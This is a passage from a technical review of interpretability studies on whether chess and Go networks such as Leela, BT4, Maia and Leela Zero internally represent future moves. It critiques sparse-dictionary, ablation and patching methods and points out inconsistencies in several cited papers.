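$$h^+ = [\,h(s_0);\ h(s_t^+)\,], \qquad h^- = [\,h(s_0);\ h(s_t^-)\,]$$

$h^+$ and $h^-$ have the same first half. The second half comes from the optimal continuation in $h^+$ and from a suboptimal one in $h^-$. The starting position is meant to serve as a reference, so that the dictionary can separate what was already there from what the continuation added.

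Leela's input format makes this harder, because the network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the board is flipped on Black's turn. Positions one move apart can therefore have very different activations. Poupart found that a feature can look different for White and for Black, and suggests that both positions in a pair should perhaps have the same side to move.

### The contrastive loss

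The encoder turns each joined vector into a list of feature activities $f$, which Poupart divides into two parts, $f = [c; d]$. The c-features should describe what the two continuations have in common, and the d-features what distinguishes them. The usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity do not produce this division, so he adds a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1\,\big]$$

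The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each feature's activity in $d^+$ by its activity in $d^-$. There is no penalty for a c-feature that is equally active on both continuations, or for a d-feature that is inactive on at least one of them.

The knight sacrifice from the first section can serve as an example. In the good continuation, the rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives mate. In a poor one, it stays on d4. Take a dictionary with only two features and look at the square h4. Feature A stands for "this square was empty at the start" and has an activity of 2.0 in both pairs. Feature B stands for "a rook gives mate from here" and has an activity of 0.8 for the good continuation and 0 for the poor one. The loss then depends on which feature is the c-feature and which is the d-feature:

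| Case | $c^+$ | $c^-$ | $d^+$ | $d^-$ | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the c-feature, B the d-feature | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B is the c-feature, A the d-feature | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 + 4.0 = 4.8 |
| As in the first row, but B is also weakly active on the poor line | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| As in the first row, but B is never active | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

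Swapping the two features substantially raises the loss, so training puts shared content into $c$ and distinguishing content into $d$. In the third row, lowering $d^-$ by a small amount reduces the loss by 0.8 times that amount, while lowering $d^+$ by the same amount reduces it by only 0.3 times that amount. The weaker activity therefore tends to shrink faster, until the feature is active on only one continuation.

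The last row shows a weakness. The contrastive loss is also zero when the d-features are never active and so carry no information. Reconstruction works against this, and Poupart also trains a linear classifier on the d-features to tell optimal continuations from suboptimal ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pm} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \mathcal{P}(d^+) - \log\big(1 - \mathcal{P}(d^-)\big)\big]$$

$\mathcal{P}(d)$ is the probability the classifier gives to "optimal". Suppose it computes this by applying the logistic function to $5d - 2$. In the first row of the table, it gives the good continuation a probability of 0.88 and the poor one 0.12, for a loss of 0.25. If feature B is never active, the best the classifier can do is give both a probability of 0.5, which raises the loss to 1.39.

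Poupart adds another loss term that trains the c-features to reconstruct $h(s_0)$, so that they capture information about the starting position. He also multiplies each activation in the sparsity penalty by the length of the feature's decoder vector. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, without making the dictionary any sparser.

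### The trained dictionary

The positions come from about 20,000 games of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between chess programs. Poupart skipped the prepared opening moves and at least the first 20 plies of each game. He reports 20 million remaining positions, which would be a thousand per game, so one of the two numbers may be wrong. He sampled continuations from 200,000 random positions for training and 20,000 for testing. Unlike the puzzles in the probe studies, these positions were not filtered for a forced line of play, so many are probably quiet, with several almost equally good moves.

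The dictionary has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active on average for one sample. Poupart compares this with the 256 activations per square, a reduction of about 71%, but 73 features are still a lot to interpret for a single square. The reconstruction accounts for 81% of the variance in the activations ($R^2 = 0.81$), and the dictionary misses whatever the network represents in the other 19%. The results on the validation data are almost identical, so the autoencoder as a whole did not simply memorize its training samples.

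The contrastive loss was still 10.7 at the end of training, while the activities of all features in a sample add up to 26.7. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the contrastive loss includes products of activities, but the separation between c and d is clearly incomplete. Poupart checked it by training a new linear classifier on each part of the dictionary and testing it on unseen positions:

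| Features | Active on under 0.1% of samples | Active on over 10% | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-features | 153 | 58 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| d-features | 0 | 119 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 153 | 177 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

Poupart writes that the classifier does better with c-features than with d-features, but his table shows the d-features ahead on all three measures. The table is more plausible, since the d-features are the ones he trained to distinguish the continuations.

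Either way, the scores are low. If optimal and suboptimal samples are equally common, as they are in the loss, the scores correspond to accuracies of about 54%, 57% and 58%, compared with 50% for chance. All three F1 scores are also below the 0.67 of a classifier that always predicts "optimal". The c-features should ideally do no better than chance, but they are only three percentage points behind the d-features.

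The weak result may have several causes. Each sample is a single square, and most squares look much the same whether or not a player has just made a mistake elsewhere. Some of the suboptimal moves may be nearly as good as the optimal one, and the two players' mistakes may partly cancel out. The dictionary may also have lost the relevant information. A classifier trained on the raw activations would help distinguish these explanations, but Poupart reports no such comparison. On his project page, he summarizes similar criticism from reviewers for a 2024 ICML workshop, who thought the scores were "barely above threshold levels" and that he should have compared the CSAE with standard sparse autoencoders and other methods.

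Poupart calls the rarely active features in the table "dead". All 153 of them are c-features, which he takes as a sign that he gave the c-part more features than it needed. In the d-part, 119 features are active on more than a tenth of all samples. Such a feature could still be useful, but it is unlikely to represent a specific tactical idea, because such ideas should be rare.

Poupart also clustered the test samples twice, once by their c-features and once by their d-features. The two groupings were nearly uncorrelated, which suggests that the two sets of features hold different information. He then used entropy, which is zero if all the samples in a cluster agree, to measure how mixed each cluster is with respect to the square, the continuation and whether the continuation is optimal. He found no clear difference in entropy between the two groupings.

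The paper lists optimality entropies of 2.5 for the c-features and 2.9 for the d-features. Optimality has only two possible labels, so its entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Two columns have probably been swapped, in which case the correct values are the 0.57 and 0.62 listed for the continuations. If these were calculated with natural logarithms, they are close to the maximum, and the typical cluster contains fairly similar numbers of good and poor continuations, even when the clustering uses d-features.

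### Protection, rook threats and a corner square

To interpret individual features, Poupart looked at the 16 samples that activated each one most strongly and drew the feature's activity on the full board. He presents two features that he calls cherry-picked.

One feature seems linked to protection. On one board, it is active on the king, on a square where the king would traditionally be safe, and on the path between them. On another, the black king is in serious danger, and Poupart suggests that bringing the queen back might be a safe move. The other feature seems linked to rook threats, for both colors. In one example, a black rook should move to the highlighted square to give check. In the other, a white rook should capture a knight.

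These descriptions are plausible, but a few boards can support several interpretations. King safety and rook moves matter in a large share of chess positions, so a reader could find one of them in many boards chosen for some other reason. Poupart does not report the rook feature's precision or recall for actual threats. The reviewers objected that the examples do not show that each feature has a single meaning.

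He also shows two kinds of unwanted features. One is active mainly on the corner square a1, almost regardless of the position, and sometimes on a8 instead, which is the same corner after Leela flips the board. Another is active on almost every square of a board from one continuation and inactive on the other board he shows. Poupart compares features like this to a lookup table and suspects that the c-features in particular have overfitted to certain continuations.

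Both kinds of feature could produce misleading matches with future moves. Rooks often start on a1 and move along the first rank, so a feature for that corner would correlate somewhat with rook moves even without look-ahead. A feature that recognizes one continuation would predict its next move perfectly, but only because that continuation was in the training data. A fair evaluation would therefore have to use games that the dictionary was not trained on and account for how often each kind of move lands on each square.

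Poupart also grouped the features themselves into a tree, hoping that a person could review whole families of features at once. Some clusters appeared, but many features were outliers. The clusters depended on when the features were active and could not be recovered from their directions in the dictionary. He didn't name the clusters or use them to identify a type of plan. After the reviews, he wrote that he had no clear idea how people would use the method in practice and might remove it.

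### Do the features belong to a plan?

Poupart concludes that he found interpretable features "linked to the model plans". The second half of the input weakens this claim, because a feature may describe only the later board that the network has received.

The two features on h4 show how easily this can happen. Feature B could just as well stand for "there is a rook on this square". Its activity would still be positive for the good continuation and zero for the poor one, so the contrastive loss would still be zero. Any difference in piece placement is enough to satisfy the loss. Three plies into a continuation, the board history in the network's input also normally includes the starting position and the boards in between, so the activations can contain the moves just played as well as their result.

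The classifier does not rule out such a description either. The score that makes a continuation "optimal" includes the network's own evaluation of the position after each move. The network computes this evaluation again when it receives the later position, so its activations for that position should partly encode the evaluation. A d-feature that roughly means "this position is good for White" could therefore help the classifier even if it is unrelated to a plan.

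The method would also put genuine anticipation in the wrong part of the dictionary. Suppose the network already represents the rook's move to h4 when it receives the starting position. This information is in $h(s_0)$, which is the same in $h^+$ and $h^-$. A feature that depends only on this half has the same activity in both pairs. If that activity is 0.8, the feature adds nothing to the loss as a c-feature but adds $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ as a d-feature. Training therefore pushes anticipating features into the c-part, while Poupart looks for planning concepts in the d-part.

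A d-feature could still involve anticipation if it compares the two halves. For example, it might be active only if the starting position's activations point to h4 and a rook has arrived there in the later position. To find such a feature, a researcher could keep the later position fixed and replace $h(s_0)$ with activations from an unrelated starting position. A feature that only describes the later board would stay about as active, while one that compares the two would become less active. Poupart notes that he paid little attention to comparisons between the starting and later boards, and that they may provide the most natural interpretations of his features.

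After the first version of the paper, Poupart added an ablation study with Lichess puzzles, which he reports on a poster for the ICML workshop. He first recorded the network's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. He then replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, removed one feature at a time and measured how much the perplexity and the quality of the reconstruction changed. Removing CSAE features had more effect on performance, while removing features of a standard sparse autoencoder had more effect on the reconstruction. He shows this in a density plot, without summary numbers.

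The ablation partly answers two of the reviewers' objections because it compares the CSAE with a standard sparse autoencoder and measures the effect on the network's output. Poupart calls the effect on performance "planning impact", but removing a feature for the queen's current position would also make the network worse at puzzles. The experiment therefore suggests that the network uses some of the information in the CSAE features, but it does not show that this information concerns later moves. The poster also does not specify which later position he paired with each puzzle, which affects what the removed features could contain. Poupart lists "shallow feature relevance analysis" among the limitations.

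### A test on the starting position alone

A test for anticipation has to compute the features from $h(s_0)$ only. The simplest way is to train a standard sparse autoencoder on single positions. Poupart trained such autoencoders on several layers of his four networks. He used them to compare the networks and found that the number of active features tends to rise in later layers and to be lower in stronger networks. He did not compare the autoencoders' features with future moves.

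The comparison could use puzzles with a nearly forced reply, like those in the probe studies, and label the square where the third move lands. A feature active on random squares would have a precision of about 1.6%. An anticipating feature should be much more precise, including in puzzles where the third move lands on a different square from the first two. It should also be more precise than features of the present board, such as "a rook can reach this square", which would already exclude most of the 64 squares.

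The existing CSAE could be tested in a similar way, though its encoder takes two positions as input. A researcher could keep the starting position of the knight sacrifice fixed and change the continuation in the second half. If a feature is active on h4 even when the rook never goes there in the continuation, its activity must come from the starting position or from something the continuations share. Using $h(s_0)$ for both halves would remove the later position, but the encoder was not trained on such pairs, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.

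If a feature passes, the next step is to switch it off in the starting position and check whether the knight sacrifice becomes less likely. If no feature passes, the dictionary may have missed the third move, or the network may not represent it. Distinguishing these would require a new probe, because the look-ahead probes for chess were trained on a transformer and Poupart's dictionary was trained on an older convolutional network.

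Poupart has moved toward such a test but has not published one in the work described here. In December 2024 he posted a draft, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), on his website. It explains the study by Jenner and colleagues and refers to his own sparse autoencoder study as "preliminary work". He planned to repeat their probing and patching experiments with lczerolens, his software library for interpreting Leela's networks, but the sections for the results are empty. lczerolens' *Tutorials* (2024) lists one notebook on learned look-ahead and another on training sparse autoencoders, so the tools for a combined experiment are available. His next paper on interpretability, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is about systems with several learning agents.

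## What does sparse decomposition of Leela's transformer show about future moves?

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds dictionaries for every layer of BT4, one of Leela's newer transformers, and traces how the features lead to a move. These features depend only on the input for the current position, unlike Poupart's contrastive features, so a feature that predicted a specific later move would count as an anticipating feature.

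### A different transformer from the probe studies

The probe studies used a different network from BT4. Sandmann and colleagues identify the probed network as T82-768x15x24h. Both networks have 15 layers, but BT4 has longer vectors and 32 attention heads per layer instead of 24. Head 12 in layer 12 of the probed network has no particular relation to the head with the same number in BT4, and nobody has published look-ahead probe scores for BT4 alongside these features. The probe results are therefore only a rough guide to what a dictionary for BT4 should contain.

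BT4 is strong enough to make look-ahead plausible. Lin and colleagues tested it without search on Lichess puzzles that end in checkmate, and it solved 99.6% of the mates in one, 97.0% of the mates in two and 70.7% of the mates in five. A mate in five takes nine plies, but they do not specify whether BT4 had to find every move or only the first.

### Replacing each layer with sparse features

Each of the transformer's 15 layers has an attention part followed by a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each square's vector separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse substitute for each of these 30 parts.

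For the MLPs, they used top-k transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They set $k$ to 30, so at most 30 features contribute to the output on each square.

The substitute for attention is called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, and comes from research on language models. An ordinary attention head transfers many numbers between squares, which may represent several unrelated things. A Lorsa feature transfers only one:

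$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

Here $w_V$ extracts a single number from the vector $x_j$ at square $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$. The feature adds a fixed direction scaled by $z_i$ to the vector at square $i$. Again, only 30 features per square remain active.

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square. Suppose a Lorsa feature has an activity of 2.0 on h7, and 1.8 of this comes from d3, where White has a bishop. The feature probably carries information about the bishop's influence on h7. This is useful for studying look-ahead because Jenner and colleagues found information moving from the square of a later move to the square of the first one, and a Lorsa feature could show both squares.

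Lin and colleagues trained the substitutes on 800 million squares from 12.5 million positions in ordinary Lichess games. Each of the 30 parts has 16,384 features, for a total of about 490,000. A single position can activate up to 57,600 features, counting a feature once for each square where it is active.

Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, scored samples of these features for consistency from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual MLP neurons. The players did not see which squares contributed to the Lorsa features, so the Lorsa score may be too low. The dictionary features are clearly more interpretable than the network's own neurons, but the scores don't measure whether the features concern the future.

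### What the labeled features refer to

To label a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, proposed an interpretation and wrote a rule that a program could check. For example, one rule requires that a pawn of the player to move can capture an enemy piece on the square. A feature counts as active if it exceeds 10% of its maximum. They published precision and recall for 21 features, which fall into the following groups according to what the rules refer to:

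| What the rule refers to | Number of features | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the present board, their reach and the squares around them | 9 | Squares that the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Possible captures, checks and mating threats | 8 | Squares where the player's queen or rook could give check (layer 13) | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The network's evaluation of the position | 2 | Every square, if the value exceeds 0.8 (layer 14) | 89.9% | 41.6% |
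| The network's next move | 2 | Target square of its preferred move (layer 14) | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A specific later move or reply | 0 | | | |

Both next-move features come from the last layer. The target-square feature has an F1 of 0.88, so it is close to a complete representation of where the piece will land. The source-square feature has a precision of 88.0% but a recall of only 1.7%, so it probably covers a narrow type of move. Both features show that the dictionary captures part of the network's decision, but that alone isn't evidence of look-ahead.

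Some threat features come closer to representing future moves. One is active where the enemy queen threatens mate in one, with a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 10.0%. Another, with a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 39.5%, concerns checks that an enemy rook or queen could give within two moves, even if up to two pieces stand in the way. If the enemy needed both moves, the check would come on the fourth ply. However, a program can detect these threats from the present board alone. A threat feature will also often be active when the threatened move never happens because the player prevents it.

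The labels can also sound more forward-looking than the rules behind them. Lin and colleagues interpret the layer 13 feature in the table as marking squares from which the player's queen or rook gives checkmate, but their rule only requires a check. More than a third of the feature's activations don't meet even this easier criterion.

BT4 may still have anticipating features despite the zero in the last row. The 21 features are a selection of interpretable ones, not a random sample of the 490,000. Lin and colleagues also did not compare any feature with the third move of a principal variation, so they could have overlooked features that predict it. Many rules have low recall, possibly because the feature responds to a narrower pattern than the rule describes, and part of that pattern could involve a later move.

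### Tracing features to a move

The labels describe features one at a time. To find out which of them influence a particular move, Lin and colleagues construct what they call a reasoning pathway. They run BT4 on a position and then remove the contribution of one active feature $f$ at a time. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the effect on move $m$ is the change in its probability:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(f, m) = P(m)_{\text{without } f} - P(m)$$

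For their main example, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects. They then removed each one again and measured how much this changed the activity of the others in later parts of the network. If the relative change exceeded 10%, they drew a link between the two features. Finally, they grouped features with related meanings by hand.

A feature enters the pathway only if removing it changes the move's probability. This is an advantage over a probe, which can succeed on information the network never uses. The method can still miss a feature that has close substitutes in other layers, because removing that feature alone makes little difference.

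In the main example, White can mate in one by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3, where the bishop on d3 protects it after the capture. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to taking a knight on g7 with a pawn. A third move gets 26.1%. The position is unusual, since BT4 fails on only 0.4% of the mates in one in the puzzle test.

The pathway for the mating move begins with features for the current board. In layer 0, a Lorsa feature represents the squares that Black's rook protects along a rank. With the rook on f7, the feature is active on g7 but not on h7, because Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook. In layers 1, 7 and 8, three Lorsa features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Other features on h7 indicate a possible queen check in layer 1, a target for the queen in layer 8, and a capture with check in layer 13. The vectors for h3 and h7 after the last layer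 then determine the move's score.

Lin and colleagues tested several parts of this account by changing features and rerunning the network:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the contribution of d3 to h7 in the three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of the three bishop features | 0.7% |
| Copy the activity of the rook feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
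| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

Removing the bishop features' contribution has only a small effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network stores the same information in several layers, and the three features do write in very similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97. Subtracting their contribution twice is a much stronger intervention and may also suppress other information along those directions, so the drop to 0.7% doesn't measure the importance of these three features alone.

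If the rook protected h7, Black could answer the capture by taking the queen. Copying the rook feature makes the network behave as if this reply were possible, and the features for the queen's attack on h7 in layers 1 and 8 disappear. BT4 can therefore take a reply into account by representing only which squares the rook protects now, without representing the reply as a future move.

The last two changes concern the network's mistake. Lin and colleagues think BT4 puts too much weight on its defensive position and call this "defensive fixation". This resembles the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in the late layers of T82, but the evidence here is weaker. Removing a layer 0 feature for a pawn is almost the same as removing the pawn, and this pawn protects White's queen on h3, so the network may simply be responding to a different position.

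The proposed intermediate steps also explain only a small part of the change. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of mate by almost 62 percentage points, while suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised it by 3.6 points. Copying a feature for rook and queen checks from g2 to g7 reduced the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

### The knight sacrifice and other longer lines

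A mate in one can't show whether BT4 represents its own later moves, but Lin and colleagues describe four more positions in an appendix. One has the same line as the puzzle from the first section, in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. BT4 chooses the knight move. The pathway includes both features for the black pawn's protection of g6 and a group of features for rook attacks on h4. A Lorsa feature in layer 14 helps carry this information back to g6.

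This is the most direct evidence so far that an unsupervised dictionary can find content related to the third ply. The transfer also runs in the same direction as the one Jenner and colleagues found in head L12H12. The timing may differ, since Sandmann and colleagues report that the importance of the third move's square in T82 declines after layer 11, while the BT4 feature operates in the last layer. One position is not enough to establish a general difference.

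The features on h4 are in the pathway because removing each of them changes the knight move's probability. Lin and colleagues do not report the size of these changes. They also don't compare removing all the rook features at once with removing an unrelated group of similar strength, so it is hard to judge how much the choice of the knight move depends on the rook features.

The features may instead describe the present board. The rook can already move to h4, where it would be on the same file as the black king with only a pawn in between. BT4 has a feature for threats by an enemy rook or queen that allows for two pieces in the way, and it may well have similar features for the player's own rook. Such a feature would be active on h4 even if BT4 had not anticipated the pawn leaving the file.

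Moving the knight to a square from which it can't reach g6, while leaving the rook, the pawn and the king in place, could help distinguish these explanations. If the features on h4 stayed equally active, they would describe the alignment of the rook and the king. If they became much weaker, they would depend on the sacrifice in some way. Lin and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could try this, preferably on many similar puzzles.

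The other three positions contain these later events:

| BT4's move | Later event in the pathway | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A knight move that defends h7 | The opponent threatens mate on h7 | 2 plies |
| Queen to c4, with check | The opponent's queen threatens mate | 2 plies |
| Knight to e5, a sacrifice | Black may reply with the queen to e7; White may then play the queen to f7 or the bishop to g2 | 2 and 3 plies |

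In the first of these, a Lorsa feature in layer 13 is active on h7 and seems to represent that the knight can defend this square. Another, in layer 14, carries information from h7 to the square where the knight will land. Lin and colleagues describe this as look-ahead that leads to an action. The feature on h7 would nevertheless look wrong if compared with the moves of the game, because the knight move prevents the mate. An evaluation that uses only the principal variation as its label can therefore miss features for lines the network avoids.

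The knight sacrifice on e5 is harder to interpret. BT4 gives it 42.7%, and Lin and colleagues write that a player in their group rated above 2100 might miss it. Their account of the pathway includes opening a file for a rook and escaping a bishop's attack, as well as the moves in the table. They only suggest this account and report no interventions for it. Someone who already knows the move is good can easily recognize a familiar plan in a large group of features.

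The longest horizon in these examples is three plies, although BT4 solves many puzzles with much longer lines. Lin and colleagues write that their knight sacrifice result supports the earlier evidence of look-ahead and gives a more detailed account of it. They did not train a probe on BT4 or count how often their features identify the right third move, so the comparison is based on a single position.

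### Alternative moves in parallel

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about different moves in parallel. They tested this by constructing pathways for its two most probable moves in each position and keeping the 100 most influential features of each. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two sets of features, their overlap is

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. When the two moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%, or about 24 features. The overlap was 8.39% when the moves' probabilities differed by less than 20 percentage points, and 1.63% when they differed by more than 80 points.

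The low overlap suggests that the network mostly evaluates alternative moves with different features. However, the analysis may overstate the separation by counting the same feature on different squares as separate features, such as rook attacks on h4 and rook attacks on another square. Two moves to different parts of the board would then share few features even if the network evaluated both the same way.

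The 1.63% figure also warrants some caution. If two moves' probabilities differ by more than 80 percentage points, the smaller one must be below 10%. Lin and colleagues mainly trace moves with a probability above 25% because the effects on less likely moves are noisier. Some features in the second set may therefore have little to do with the move.

In the positions with a clear favorite, removing one feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% for features in the other move's pathway. This supports the idea that each move has its own chain of computations, although the second move was very unlikely in these positions.

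"Parallel" here refers to alternative first moves. These measurements do not show whether BT4 computes the first move, the reply and the third move at the same time or one after another. Testing that would require identifying features for each step of a line and comparing the layers in which they appear. The patching experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* address this question more directly, because they change squares from later in one line and measure the effect on the first move of another.

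In 1,000 random positions, Lin and colleagues also added up the effects of features on each square. The share from the preferred move's source and target squares rose from layer to layer and was close to 100% by layer 14. This is expected, because the policy output reads only these two squares. A feature on another square, such as h4 in the knight sacrifice, therefore has to pass on its information before the end of the network.

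### What the features leave out

The sparse substitutes reproduce BT4 only approximately. For each of the 30 parts, the average size of the error is less than 30% of the average size of the output, and the substitute explains more than 60% of the variance. Explained variance is the less favorable measure because it excludes the constant part of the output, which is easy to reproduce. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers, where a substantial share of the variance is unexplained.

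A gap here is inconvenient because the third move's target square matters most in the middle and late layers of T82. If BT4 works similarly, the Lorsa features may fail to reproduce some of the relevant computation.

The error doesn't disrupt the interventions, because Lin and colleagues make their changes in the original network. But the part of the computation that the sparse substitutes miss still influences BT4's moves, and no feature in the pathway represents it. A pathway without a feature for the third move is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores that move. Lin and colleagues don't report how well BT4 plays with the sparse substitutes in place of its own layers, which would help show how much the missing part matters.

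In a master's thesis, Zhang (2026) ran such a test on a transformer that predicts legal moves in 6×6 Othello. With a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder in any one layer, accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the original. Zhang trained both directly to preserve the network's predictions, a different objective from matching each layer's output.

Even so, the Othello network's features became harder to label in later layers. In the first layer, 58.1% of the transcoder features matched a combination of handwritten rules about the game with an F1 above 0.99, but a smaller share did deeper in the network. The network only learned which moves are legal, so this decline is not a sign of planning. Similarly, a late BT4 feature that fits no rule for the present board may describe something complicated about that board rather than anything about a later one.

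### Dictionaries for networks that imitate human players

Two other chess studies apply dictionaries to transformers that predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on the fourth and fifth of Maia-3's eight layers because these seemed the easiest to interpret. Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, in which the features of the fourth layer also help reproduce the output of the fifth. Its average squared error was 1.6%.

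This study gives no precision or recall figures, but it samples features more fairly than the BT4 study. Monroe and colleagues took the first 20 features in each layer's arbitrary ordering and described 38 of them. They could not interpret six and only partly understood a seventh. Most of the others concern the present board, such as a pinned knight or a square a bishop controls, or a move the player could make now. Two layer 4 features concern what an enemy pawn may do later. One is active on squares the pawn controls or will control, and the other on squares important for its advance.

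These two descriptions are compatible with anticipation, but a pawn has few possible moves, so the network could derive both from the pawn's current square. The choice of Maia-3's fourth and fifth layers may also have reduced the chance of finding later moves. Those layers are near the middle of the network, whereas probes on T82 decode the third move best in a late layer.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, an earlier network that predicts the move of a player with a given rating. The study selected positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. When the network was predicting weak players' moves, amplifying suitable features of a sparse autoencoder raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

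Jiao and colleagues chose the features for their relation to chess concepts such as threats and king safety, all of which a program can determine from the current board. Their result is a useful comparison for the BT4 pathways because a feature can strongly influence which move a network prefers, and even lead it to the best move, without representing any later move.

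## What is known about future moves inside Go networks?

Searches of research papers and the web found no sparse autoencoder, transcoder or other dictionary trained on the activations of KataGo, Leela Zero or a similar Go network. The closest published dictionaries are those Karvonen and colleagues trained on sixth-layer activations from language models for chess and Othello. The evidence on Go comes from other methods and mostly concerns one tactic, the ladder.

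### A capture on the fifteenth ply

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

In a ladder, every move by the attacker leaves the defender's group with one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain a second, and the attacker fills one of the two. The diagram shows a ladder on a 7×7 board. X marks Black's starting stones and O marks White's. The numbers give the order of play, and Black plays the odd-numbered moves.

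```
    A   B   C   D   E   F   G
7   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
6   .   .   X   .   .   .   .
5   .   X   O   1   .   .   .
4   .   X   2   4   5   .   .
3   .   .   3   6   8   9   .
2   .   .   .   7  10  12  13
1   .   .   .   .  11  14  15
```

Black's first move leaves the white stone on C5 with one liberty, C4. White extends to C4 and has two liberties, C3 and D4, until Black plays C3. This repeats down to the corner, where White runs out of room and Black captures eight stones on the fifteenth ply.

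If there is also a white stone on F2 at the start, White connects to it on the tenth ply, and the group has three liberties. Black's next move no longer threatens to capture, so White gets a free turn to attack the black stones along the ladder, most of which have only two liberties. Go players call the stone on F2 a ladder breaker, and Black has to notice it before playing D5.

Ladders are a natural test of anticipation because the line of play is long but hardly branches. On a full board they often run for dozens of moves and depend on stones on the opposite side, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The forum user xela, who tested Leela Zero on ladders, puts the length at about 60 moves in *How LZ reads out ladders*. By comparison, the chess probes described earlier reached seven plies at most.

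### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how the largest Leela Zero network judges ladders without any search. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, and this network has 40 blocks of convolutional layers with 256 channels each. Its input is the last eight board positions and the color to move, with no separate information about ladders.

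Du generated 50 pairs of boards in which both boards had the same ladder but only one had a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, corresponding to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The network's output therefore distinguishes the two cases in a single forward pass, at least for simple ladders.

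To find out where it does so, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the network's run on the board without one. If $\ell$ is the log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a replacement is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 100% means the network treats the board as if the breaker were there. Most of the difference passed through channel 118 in the first five blocks. The table converts the effects into approximate probabilities, using the averages above.

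| Board | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker | 0% | 39.7% |
| No breaker, channel 244 replaced in the first five blocks | 15.7% | about 27% |
| No breaker, channel 118 replaced in the first five blocks | 79.9% | about 6% |
| Breaker | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 244 had the second-largest effect of this kind. The replacement in channel 118 changes just 1,805 numbers, one for each board point in each of the five blocks.

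The judgment also forms about as early as it can. Information moves at most two points per block in each direction, and in one of Du's examples the breaker needs at least four blocks to influence the ladder move, so the two must be at least seven points apart. A ladder takes four plies to advance one point diagonally, so covering that distance would take about 28 plies, but five blocks contain only ten convolutions. The network is therefore unlikely to play out the ladder internally at one ply per convolution. It more probably checks whether a stone lies in the ladder's path.

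Another of Du's tests supports this reading. Moving one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder changed the policy completely, but the activations in channel 118 barely changed. The channel seems to respond to a stone in a certain direction whether or not there is a ladder for it to break, so by itself it would be a poor predictor of a capture. By the definitions used for chess, this is a feature of the present board, although it has a large causal effect on a decision whose consequences lie many plies ahead.

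Some later part of the network has to combine the breaker with the shape of the ladder, because the move's probability depends on both. Du did not find a compact mechanism for this. Direct effects on the output were close to zero before block 10 and then spread over many blocks, a few of which worked against the right answer. Channel 118's signal also comes from many places. Du identified 154 block-channel combinations that help produce it, but together they recovered only 31.5% of the difference between the boards.

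The study tested a narrow range of ladders. All 50 pairs have ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left, and two colleagues of Du found similar but separate channels for the other directions. The ladders have only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. Du attributes the lower accuracy on longer ladders to the training data, since players almost never play a ladder out in real games.

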